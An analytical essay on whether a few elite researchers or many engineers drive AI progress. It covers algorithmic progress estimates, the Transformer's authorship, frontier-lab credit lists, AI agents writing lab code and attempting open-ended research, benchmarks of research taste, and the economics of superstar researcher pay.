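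Even estimates that agree may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of a factor of roughly 3 or 4 a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and argues that they measure quite different things. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, accepts a potentially serious criticism of it. The model falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

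Even a fast rate of algorithmic progress would not show that researchers were producing a steady stream of ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at a constant factor of 2. Nobody invents anything during the series, so the apparent progress comes from using an old idea at larger scale.

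Better data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of design and text. With the most compute they used, 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data raised scores on a set of fairly easy tests by 12.0, while six years of better designs raised them by 3.7. All the designs were Transformers, so the comparison begins after the largest step in the table above. Beren Millidge had argued for a similar conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thinks new algorithms have recently begun to matter more.

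Gains from better data fit poorly with the view that a few thinkers drive progress, because data work employs many people. But some of these gains come from ideas, such as training a small program to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text.

### Thirty authors and their predecessors

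*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, has eight authors: Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez, Łukasz Kaiser and Illia Polosukhin. According to a footnote, they contributed equally and are listed in random order. The footnote credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace step-by-step reading with attention. Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first models, and Shazeer proposed the particular form of attention the paper uses. The others tested variants and wrote much of the code. Whether the Transformer was one person's idea therefore depends on whether the idea was to do without step-by-step reading or to build a network that worked better than an LSTM, which took most of the group.

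Attention is older than the Transformer. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation network that read word by word, so that the network could look back at the relevant part of the original sentence. The Transformer kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading. It also used residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip past a layer, which a Microsoft group had developed for recognising images. Layer normalisation, a method for keeping a network's internal numbers stable, came from researchers in Toronto. Deep Transformers are hard to train without these two additions. The number of people credited with the Transformer could therefore be one, eight or several dozen, depending on which contributions are counted.

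The Chinchilla paper has 22 authors, none of whom worked on the Transformer paper, and it corrects a rule from a paper with ten authors. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and worked out which combinations did best. Somebody had to suspect that the existing rule was wrong, but the rest of the work was careful measurement on a very large budget, which makes the result a different kind of idea from the Transformer.

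The two ideas behind 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress have 30 named authors between them. One idea can take a large team and draw on several earlier ones, so progress that comes from a few ideas may still depend on many people. Conversely, if one engineer had found twenty small improvements, progress would look spread out across ideas while depending on a single person.

There is some evidence that the same names recur. Shazeer, who helped develop the Transformer, was also the sole author of the 2020 paper that introduced the activation function with the gain of 1.17, and he led an influential 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts models. The Newton hypothesis predicts careers like this. However, this is one career chosen in hindsight, and two large ideas in a decade are far too few to predict who is likely to have the next one.

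### The case for thousands of engineers

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, interprets the history in nearly the opposite way. In 2022 he rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept it the same size but used a modern optimiser, measure of error and safeguards against memorising the examples. These changes cut the error rate by 60 per cent. His training run took about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days on a workstation for the original.

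The 60 per cent shows that better methods matter even for a tiny network, but Karpathy was more impressed by how much had stayed the same. In his forum post *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he considers AlexNet, the 2012 network known for a large improvement in image recognition. He thinks LeCun would have found its design and training method extremely familiar in 1989. He credits the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, wrote the software for programming graphics processors, and built the services that a separate project, ImageNet, used to label the pictures AlexNet learned from. He credits AlexNet's three creators with the "final assembly". He calls the accumulated small improvements the "dark matter" of progress.

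Compute-equivalent gain can't test this view, because it compares methods at equal performance and leaves out where the compute came from. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, which adds roughly 20 doublings to the 11.7 in the reconstruction. By this rough count, the Transformer and Chinchilla account for about a third of the combined growth, and more compute accounts for most of the rest. In their own analysis, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data.

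The measure also misses much of the engineering done inside AI laboratories. FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on a chip, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is zero. The same is true of methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, by preventing training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

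Karpathy makes a good case that a few AI researchers did not produce most of the progress in AI systems. His case is weaker against the narrower claim that a few of them produced most of the research ideas, because many of the engineers he credits worked on chips, storage and search engines rather than AI. A laboratory does not get more of that work by hiring more staff.

How much credit the Transformer deserves also depends on scale. Using figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought puts the design's gain over the LSTM at about 6-fold with 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 28-fold with 10¹⁷, and 91-fold with the compute available when the Transformer paper came out. A 91-fold gain is about 6.5 doublings, so most of the 8.5 doublings in the table above were available with 2017 budgets. In the same version of the study, the total gain from all methods between 2017 and 2025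 was 21,400-fold, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The smaller gain is about half as many doublings, so roughly half of the total progress depended on people paying for, building and running much larger training systems.

Forethought adds that with 2026 levels of compute, even a badly made Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so somebody would probably have found it by now. Compute can also determine who is able to find an idea. The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling rules perform about equally well at around 10²⁰ FLOPs, and Chinchilla's advantage becomes large only with much bigger budgets. A university group with a few dozen chips could hardly have noticed a problem with the older Kaplan rule. Differences in compute may therefore explain some of the concentration of large ideas in a few laboratories.

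## Who does what in a frontier laboratory

Frontier laboratories seldom disclose who had which idea, but some publish lists of the contributors to their models. These lists are the closest thing to an official account of how a laboratory divides its work.

### The credits for o1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI also published a page that names the people who worked on it and sorts them into groups:

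| Group | Listings |
|---|---|
| Foundational contributors | 21 |
| Research leadership | 7 |
| Core contributors | 47 |
| Contributors | 93 |
| Programme managers | 2 |
| Executive and supporting leadership | 16 |
| Safety staff, including testers and safety leaders | 70 |

The 256 listings cover about 235 people, because some appear more than once. The company had roughly 1,700 staff, according to press reports at the time, so about one employee in seven received a credit. The 21 foundational contributors and seven research leaders make up a sixth of the 168 people in the first four groups, and less than 2 per cent of the company's staff.

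OpenAI itself named 21 people as foundational, which seems to support the view that a few researchers produce most advances. That number is close to the couple of dozen people Zuckerberg thinks a breakthrough needs. One of the seven research leaders, Łukasz Kaiser, was also one of the Transformer paper's eight authors.

But OpenAI does not explain what it means by "foundational" or "core". It lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, as a foundational contributor even though he left the company four months before the release, so the label seems to be for early work that set the project's direction. An engineer who joined near the end and caught an error that would have ruined the final training run would presumably rank lower, however important that contribution was.

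Other credits use different rules. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta classifies people by how long they worked on the model. Core contributors worked on it for at least two-thirds of the project, and contributors for at least a fifth. In its 2023 credits for GPT-4, OpenAI grouped people by function. Those who worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, have titles such as throughput lead, uptime and stability lead, and hardware correctness lead. OpenAI credits one group with "training run babysitting". Even if the same people had done the same work on all three models, readers would get three different impressions of how concentrated the work was.

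A credit list shows how many people a company chose to name and whether their roles overlapped. Fifteen people appear both in o1's four research groups and among its safety staff. But OpenAI grades contributors without stating how much of the work each person did, so its 21 foundational contributors might account for nine-tenths of o1's improvement over earlier models, or for a third. The list also leaves out people whose work o1 depended on. OpenAI thanks its recruiters, its lawyers and Microsoft's cloud engineers without naming them, and it does not mention the outside researchers whose published methods it used.

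Credits also benefit the people who receive them, so everyone involved has a reason to care about more than accuracy. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on AI hiring by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a core contributor to the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model who moved to its rival Moonshot AI. He is now listed as an author of Moonshot's K3 model, and an industry source says his main contribution was in an area where Zhipu is strong.

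### Where the hours go

Credits give little information about people's daily work. The best source on that is still a set of interviews from 2024, before AI systems wrote most of the code. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, and the others were at open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

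They described research as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and analysing the result. Six of the eight stressed that forming hypotheses and planning are extremely important, and one explained that a poor choice of topic at the start harms everything after it. Yet these steps seemed to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and slow.

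One researcher Owen interviewed said that 60 per cent of their time would be automated if an AI system could implement and run well-defined experiments. This researcher recalled spending at least a month building different versions of sparse attention, which needs less computation than standard attention because each fragment of text is compared with only some of the others. Another estimated that debugging takes about 70 per cent of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging. A third thought that automating well-defined experiments would save only hours or days in a project of several months, because other parts of the work were harder. These are impressions from people with quite different jobs, and Owen did not measure anyone's time.

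The pattern would appear if a few people had the ideas and most staff carried them out, but also if nearly everybody did both. If each of a hundred researchers spent a tenth of the week on ideas and the rest on code, nine-tenths of the hours would go to implementation without there being a separate group of thinkers. The interviewees' accounts are closer to this second possibility. One said that most positions in AI combine research and engineering whatever the job title, and that people who don't do the engineering are almost always managing those who do. But the more senior interviewees spent less time on code as they took on managing others.

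### Where ideas and implementation run together

The two kinds of work are hard to separate because diagnosing a single bug can require the whole research cycle described above. Suppose a researcher codes a new network design and it performs worse than expected. The idea may be bad, the code may contain an error, or the setting that worked for the old design may not suit the new one. To find out, the researcher has to guess at a cause and devise a small test that would confirm it. According to one interviewee, the worst bugs produce no error message, so the program runs but gives wrong results.

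The same interviewee doubted that delegating the coding would help much with novel research. Writing the code yourself forces you to notice every decision, and you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. On this view, a researcher who delegates the coding loses some of the understanding that leads to the next idea.

Ideas also come at different levels. Owen distinguishes high-level planning, such as choosing a research direction, from detailed planning, such as deciding which experiments would settle a question. Senior researchers often do the first and their juniors the second. Somebody also has to choose the data, the older method to compare against and the measure of success, and these choices can affect whether a good idea appears to work. Like the engineering fixes Clark describes, these choices could count as either ideas or implementation. If they count as ideas,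 a large part of a laboratory's technical staff contributes ideas.

Chinese researchers call the knowledge that falls between the two a model's "recipe". 华尔街见闻 describes this as the model's size, its mix of data, the order of its training stages and the tricks that make it work. People learn a recipe largely by trying things that fail. It is hard to write down in full, and none of its parts has to be original.

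Epoch AI has proposed a more detailed list of AI research tasks because the standard American catalogue of occupations is too vague. The catalogue's first task for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used it to classify what the company's researchers delegate to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. In January 2026 most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August researchers were using agents more in every category, particularly for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of that use.

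OpenAI measured that fraction in tokens, the fragments of text that the agents produce, so it does not show how important planning is. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project may take thousands of lines.

### How many people can lead a large training run

Recruiters and journalists sometimes try to count the top researchers. A headhunter whom 华尔街见闻 identifies as York says only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Someone in human resources at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, says the company had a few hundred names on its list when it began to pursue core researchers in earnest in 2024.

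These are trade estimates, and neither source explains how the researchers were counted. A headhunter earns more when clients believe that candidates are rare, and ByteDance's list records the people one company wanted to hire, not everyone who could do the job. Still, both figures come from people who look for such researchers for a living, and both are well above the dozen or two that Zuckerberg mentions, even though they cover only one country.

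The article's explanation for the scarcity matters more than the number. Only a few companies own enough chips to train a very large model, and few people there get to direct the training. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so companies don't let beginners run one for practice. Such counts therefore give only a rough minimum for how many people could lead a large run. How much higher the true number is depends on how quickly a capable engineer learns the job when given the chips.

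### When AI writes the code

If implementation were the main limit on AI research, greatly increasing it at low cost should greatly speed up progress. Since 2025, the laboratories have been running something close to a test of this in their own work.

In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two expected agents that could build and run experiments from a plain-language description. Such agents arrived about two years later. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

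Anthropic says that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. Some of the new code would also not have been written otherwise. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned a person to it for that long, so the fixes did not free four years for research.

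Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Polls like this deserve caution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected to the sample size and framing of a different staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

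OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though its compute had also grown a lot. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and attendance at other office hours has dropped. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

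Progress has sped up by less than any of these numbers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

How can a company merge eight times as much code and make less than twice the progress? Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

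overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose implementation takes 60 days of a 100-day project, a figure borrowed from Owen's interviewee. If AI makes implementation four times faster, those 60 days shrink to 15 and the whole project takes 55, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 40 days of work would limit the speed-up to 2.5. If implementation had taken 90 of the 100 days, making it four times faster would have more than tripled the project's pace.

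So a speedup of less than twofold is about what we would expect from the 2024 interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that research is nearly all implementation. The calculation is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much faster implementation became. If AI made implementation less than twice as fast, including time for checking and correction, the pace of research would not double even if research were nearly all implementation.

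The other 40 days include waiting for experiments to finish, reading results, and agreeing with colleagues on what to do next, so they aren't all spent on rare insight. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. It also reports an explosion of new ideas and initiatives from staff who work with its models, far more than the company can pursue. A laboratory in that position has plenty of ideas, but it may lack good ones, people who can tell which are good, or the compute to test them.

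### Agents that could do everything except the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a smaller experiment to look more closely at what is left of research once the engineering is taken care of. They obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The team gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which could not look up the answer because the original was unpublished. They then asked researchers who had written the originals to review the agent's paper as they would any submission.

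Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for renting chips, and access to the web. The original authors helped set budgets they thought sufficient for the question, but gave no hints about promising approaches.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The team had to patch a fault in the software that ran the agents, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle alone. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

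On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewer of the second paper objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then declared that no such signal existed, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy.

Both human reviewers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, took a weak negative result as final, and moved to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. Automated reviewers told both agents that their drafts had serious faults, many of which the human reviewers later raised too,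 and the agents responded by adding caveats.

The distinction between ideas and implementation fails in practice here. The agents had plausible ideas and working code, but they lacked the detailed planning in between: choosing data that could settle the question, and recognising when a test was too weak to count. This planning has no obvious place in the view of research as a few geniuses handing ideas to a large staff of coders.

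The study is small, and its design disadvantages the agents in some ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether the model or its software was at fault, the team repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. That agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it too ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model and plans further runs with newer models.

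Agents have done much better on a research problem with a built-in score. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways in which a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could also see from the score whether each idea had helped, while those in the NeurIPS experiment had to judge that for themselves.

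Those agents had plenty of engineering ability and still fell short, so implementation can't have been their only limit. Compute may also have limited them. Both Claude agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and neither used all of its computing budget, but the original authors had worked for months and used far more chip time. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran out of money in just over two days, after spending most of it testing hypotheses before it began to scale up the one it preferred.

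A shortage of good ideas is hard to tell apart from a shortage of compute, because more of one can make up for less of the other. A researcher with unlimited compute can test every hypothesis properly, so bad choices matter little, while one who chooses well needs fewer tests. A weak experiment on a tiny dataset may come from poor judgement or from an attempt to save compute, and the paper fails in both cases. Anthropic's figure is ambiguous in the same way, since faster coding leaves the company with the same chips and the same people deciding how to use them. An experiment could separate the two shortages by giving one set of agents the same budget and a plan written by the original authors, and another set ten times the budget and no plan. Kirgis and colleagues ran neither comparison.

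## Choosing experiments well, and why a few researchers earn so much

Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It matters most when a laboratory has more ideas than it has compute to test. For example, a laboratory might have enough compute to run 100 large experiments a year, ten of which produce useful results. Hiring more people who choose equally well would still leave it with ten, because it couldn't run any more experiments. If someone whose choices succeed twice as often picked the experiments, it would get twenty, the same as if it had doubled its compute.

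Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, concludes that compute for experiments would probably still hold progress back even if AI systems supplied abundant research labour. It also concludes that better experimental design and better choice of projects could get significantly more insight from the same compute. In an older CSET survey, more AI researchers named talent than compute as limiting which projects they took on. The two findings seem to conflict, but a shortage of talent can include a lack of people who are good at choosing experiments, as well as a lack of people who can write the code.

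### How far the best researchers outdo the median

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how quickly AI systems will take over AI research, treats taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In simplified form,

research effort = taste × experiments completed

The number of experiments a laboratory can complete depends on its compute and on how fast people and programs write the code. A laboratory that chooses experiments that are twice as useful makes as much progress as one that completes twice as many.

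The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. Taste follows a log-normal distribution, so each standard deviation up the ranking multiplies it by the same factor, about 1.5. Taste is spread much more evenly than citations. The top 1 per cent of researchers would have about 3 per cent of all the taste, whereas the top 1 per cent of authors in Nielsen and Andersen's study received 21 per cent of the citations.

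These numbers come from a survey with 12 respondents, which one of the model's creators advises treating with great caution. The answers imply that each step up the ranking multiplies taste by about as much near the top as in the middle, so they don't point to a few researchers far better than everyone else. The AI Futures Project also warns that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

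As a rough check, the spread in *Q* that Sinatra and colleagues found among physicists implies that one at the 99.9th percentile would have a *Q* about four times the median. But *Q* measures citations per paper rather than insight per experiment, so the agreement with 3.7 is only mildly reassuring.

The model treats a laboratory's taste as the average taste of everyone doing research there. In a laboratory of 1,000 people with the assumed distribution, the average is about 1.09. No individual matters much on this calculation, because replacing the best researcher with a median one would lower the average by 0.0027 and the laboratory's research effort by a quarter of one per cent.

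One objection to using a plain average of researchers' taste is that leading researchers direct other people's work. If the best of the thousand researchers chose every experiment, the laboratory's taste would be 3.7 rather than 1.09, and it would get more than three times as much done. If she chose the experiments that used half the compute, it would get a little more than twice as much done. The forecasters accept that the average is crude and had meant to replace it, but they ran out of time. A more accurate version would need to track how much compute each person controls.

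No one could choose hundreds of experiments as carefully as ten, so the true figure must lie between these extremes. But the extremes are far enough apart that a leading researcher's contribution depends at least as much on how much compute she directs as on how well she chooses experiments.

Access to compute may also help researchers develop taste, since they learn which experiments are promising partly by running experiments. Some of the gap between the best and the median researcher could therefore come from unequal access to compute. If so, giving more people access would narrow the gap.

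The forecasters care about the size of the gap because they want to know whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement through better taste alone, with no extra compute or coding. The wider the gap between median and top human researchers, the more a system gains by moving from the median level to the top. In the model's central case, each doubling of research speed through taste alone takes 20 per cent longer than the last, but in 38 per cent of its simulations the doublings get faster.

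### Do researchers agree on what is worth doing?

Taste is hard to measure because nobody runs the experiments they reject, but researchers can compare one another's judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses such comparisons in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for AI models. It was made through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each question presents two proposals for AI safety research, and the right answer is the one an experienced researcher preferred.

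The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, the team added some more, and Claude then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 of these questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

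To see how far the scores reflected more than personal opinion, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before discussion, the preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion.

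The benchmark includes only the 92 clearest of these pairs. A researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. For each pair, the team drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other pair, and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. It did 77 per cent of the time, which is the benchmark's estimate of human accuracy. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, a more direct comparison gave 83 per cent.

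Seventeen per cent of the disagreements were trivial, because somebody had misread the proposal. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and another 21 per cent from different views of how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility.

An agreement rate of 53 per cent makes it hard to identify the people with the best taste, because colleagues who cannot agree on which of two proposals is better will struggle to agree on who chooses well. Taste may still be unevenly spread. A researcher who saw promise where nobody else did would disagree with the others, and TASTE would count that as an error. Claude wrote all the proposals, so many may have been close in quality, and none of the ten judges had the record of a star researcher.

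The best AI model on the test, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. Every other model, up to those of summer 2026, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the ranking of models is unreliable. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the scoring guide told them not to. The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models, because the people had discussed each proposal while the models judged alone.

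These results may not carry over to research that makes models more capable. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators expected models' taste to improve quickly in fields where results are easy to check, and distinguished these from fields where they are not. Much work on training efficiency is easy to check, since a researcher can see whether the model's error fell.

Another benchmark, from *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, uses citations instead of opinions about proposals. It ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations and tests whether a model can predict from the approach alone which ones will do well. Citations are closer to a measure of outcomes than opinions are, but a fashionable topic can bring fast citations as easily as a good choice of experiment can. Neither benchmark compares leading researchers with ordinary ones.

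### How small differences become large pay

Employers pay more to researchers they judge to be better, but a researcher paid a hundred times as much as another isn't necessarily a hundred times better. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained that large markets turn small differences in ability into large differences in pay, which he called the superstar effect.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) sets out two necessary conditions for the superstar effect. One person's work must be able to reach a large market, and employers or customers must be unable to substitute a larger quantity of lower-quality work. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. Billions could watch Bolt, and no number of slightly slower runners could have replaced him.

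For example, suppose a laboratory's AI model earns $50 billion a year. Many researchers could raise that by 1 per cent, and one could raise it by 1.1 per cent. Competition for jobs among the many holds their pay at, say, $1 million a year. The better researcher would bring in $50 million a year more than each of them, so laboratories bidding against each other would pay her up to $51 million, or 51 times as much, for an improvement only a tenth larger.

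Both conditions are necessary for her high pay. If the model earned only $50 million a year, her advantage would be worth $50,000, and her pay would be $1.05 million. If two ordinary researchers could together raise revenue by 2 per cent, no laboratory would pay her more than the $2 million it costs to hire them both.

Epoch AI thinks AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, all served by the same few models, so one improvement can reach everybody. Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for hiring better ones because compute limits the number of experiments. In the essay's example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three, while a very good researcher gets them from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they end up with the same two insights.

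The superstar in this example is 1.5 times as productive as a very good colleague, however many others the laboratory hires. If her third insight saves $40 million of compute, the laboratory can sensibly pay her $40 million more than the colleague. If the colleague earns $1 million, that means paying her 41 times as much for 1.5 times the output.

The superstar's advantage depends largely on the weaker researchers all getting the same two insights. If each got two of the ten at random, two researchers would together find 3.6 on average and three would find 4.9, so even two would outperform the superstar and cost much less. Colleagues who trained in similar places and read the same papers probably share many insights, but not all. The second condition therefore holds less well in AI research than in sprinting, and even less well in a laboratory that hires people with different backgrounds.

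Pay also depends on how many superstars there are. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently, and each extra researcher of the same quality adds much less than the one before. A laboratory that already had many superstars would pay little for another. High pay therefore reflects both how good these researchers are and how few of them employers think there are.

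### What AI researchers earn

The most reliable figures come from documents that companies have to file. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* take their figures from the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) relays a Guardian report on the accounts of OpenAI's British company. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* uses the forms that American employers file when they hire from abroad. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, reports the Wall Street Journal's analysis of OpenAI's financial records.

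| Who | Period | Pay per person | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research scientists in the US | 2025 | $245,000 to $685,000 in base salary, without shares | Dagens |
| All OpenAI staff, about 4,000 | 2025 | $1.5 million on average in shares alone | Wilkins |
| OpenAI's British company, 110 staff | 2025 | £2.3 million on average, including shares | IT之家 |
| All Anthropic staff, about 5,300 | July to September 2026 | $322,000 on average for the quarter, including shares, benefits and payroll taxes | TechRadar |
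| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 2025 | $17.96 million, including $2.75 million for security | Financial Express |
| Superstar researchers | 2026 | Over $30 million a year, estimated from news reports | Epoch AI |

All the company averages include staff who aren't researchers. OpenAI's London office, for example, also employs salespeople and government-affairs staff, and the highest pay there goes to researchers. Anthropic's accounts leave out part of what staff receive. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, the company would not count one kind of share award as a cost until it had completed its public offering.

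The most famous and most disputed figure is $100 million, the top signing bonus that Meta reportedly offered leading researchers in July 2025 to join its new superintelligence laboratory. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) presents the differing accounts. Sam Altman of OpenAI confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also confirmed the reports and called the sums fairly cheap compared with the value a company creates. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anybody had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

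These accounts may be compatible. A package worth $100 million over four years comes to $25 million a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for superstars. Such a package need not include a large signing bonus. But Altman and Mann were describing a rival's offers, and Meta had its own reasons to play them down. The $100 million is best treated as the top of the reported offers, not as a salary anyone is known to have earned.

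Pay in China is similarly skewed, though the figures come from headhunters and employees rather than company accounts. According to 华尔街见闻, ordinary researchers at large companies earn 2 to 3 million yuan a year. Perhaps 10 to 20 people at a big company earn more than 10 million, and a few at the very top get packages of 100 million or more. The top packages are thus about 40 times ordinary pay. Epoch AI estimates that superstars earn about 30 times as much as colleagues on $1 million.

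### Secrets, management and rivalry

Employers also have reason to pay a great deal for researchers of ordinary ability. A researcher who changes jobs knows which expensive experiments failed at the old one, and repeating them might cost the new employer a fortune. 华尔街见闻 reports that technical details start to leak during job interviews. It also credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with quickly improving ByteDance's work on models that handle images and video. ByteDance was paying for both his skill and what he had learned at Alibaba, and we can't tell from his pay how much each was worth. Such knowledge should lose its value sooner than taste does, because methods change.

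Management adds value in a different way. If someone directs experiments that cost $400 million a year and chooses 5 per cent better than the next candidate, the improvement is worth $20 million. Most of that sum reflects the size of the budget, since the same person with a budget of $4 million would add only $200,000. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Epoch AI uses as an example of a superstar, recently described himself as a manager.

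Competition between laboratories raises pay further. If laboratories believe they are competing for a $1 trillion prize, nearly all of which will go to the winner, a researcher who raises one laboratory's chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million to it. Epoch AI notes that this could push pay well beyond what the work is worth to society, and compares the laboratories to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second sooner.

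Employers may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor. 宁 argues that laboratories set their offers by what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million a year to either of two laboratories, and each would also lose $20 million in business if she joined the other. Each should be willing to bid up to $30 million for her. If one laboratory closed, the other would no longer have a reason to offer the extra $20 million, even though she would be as good as before.

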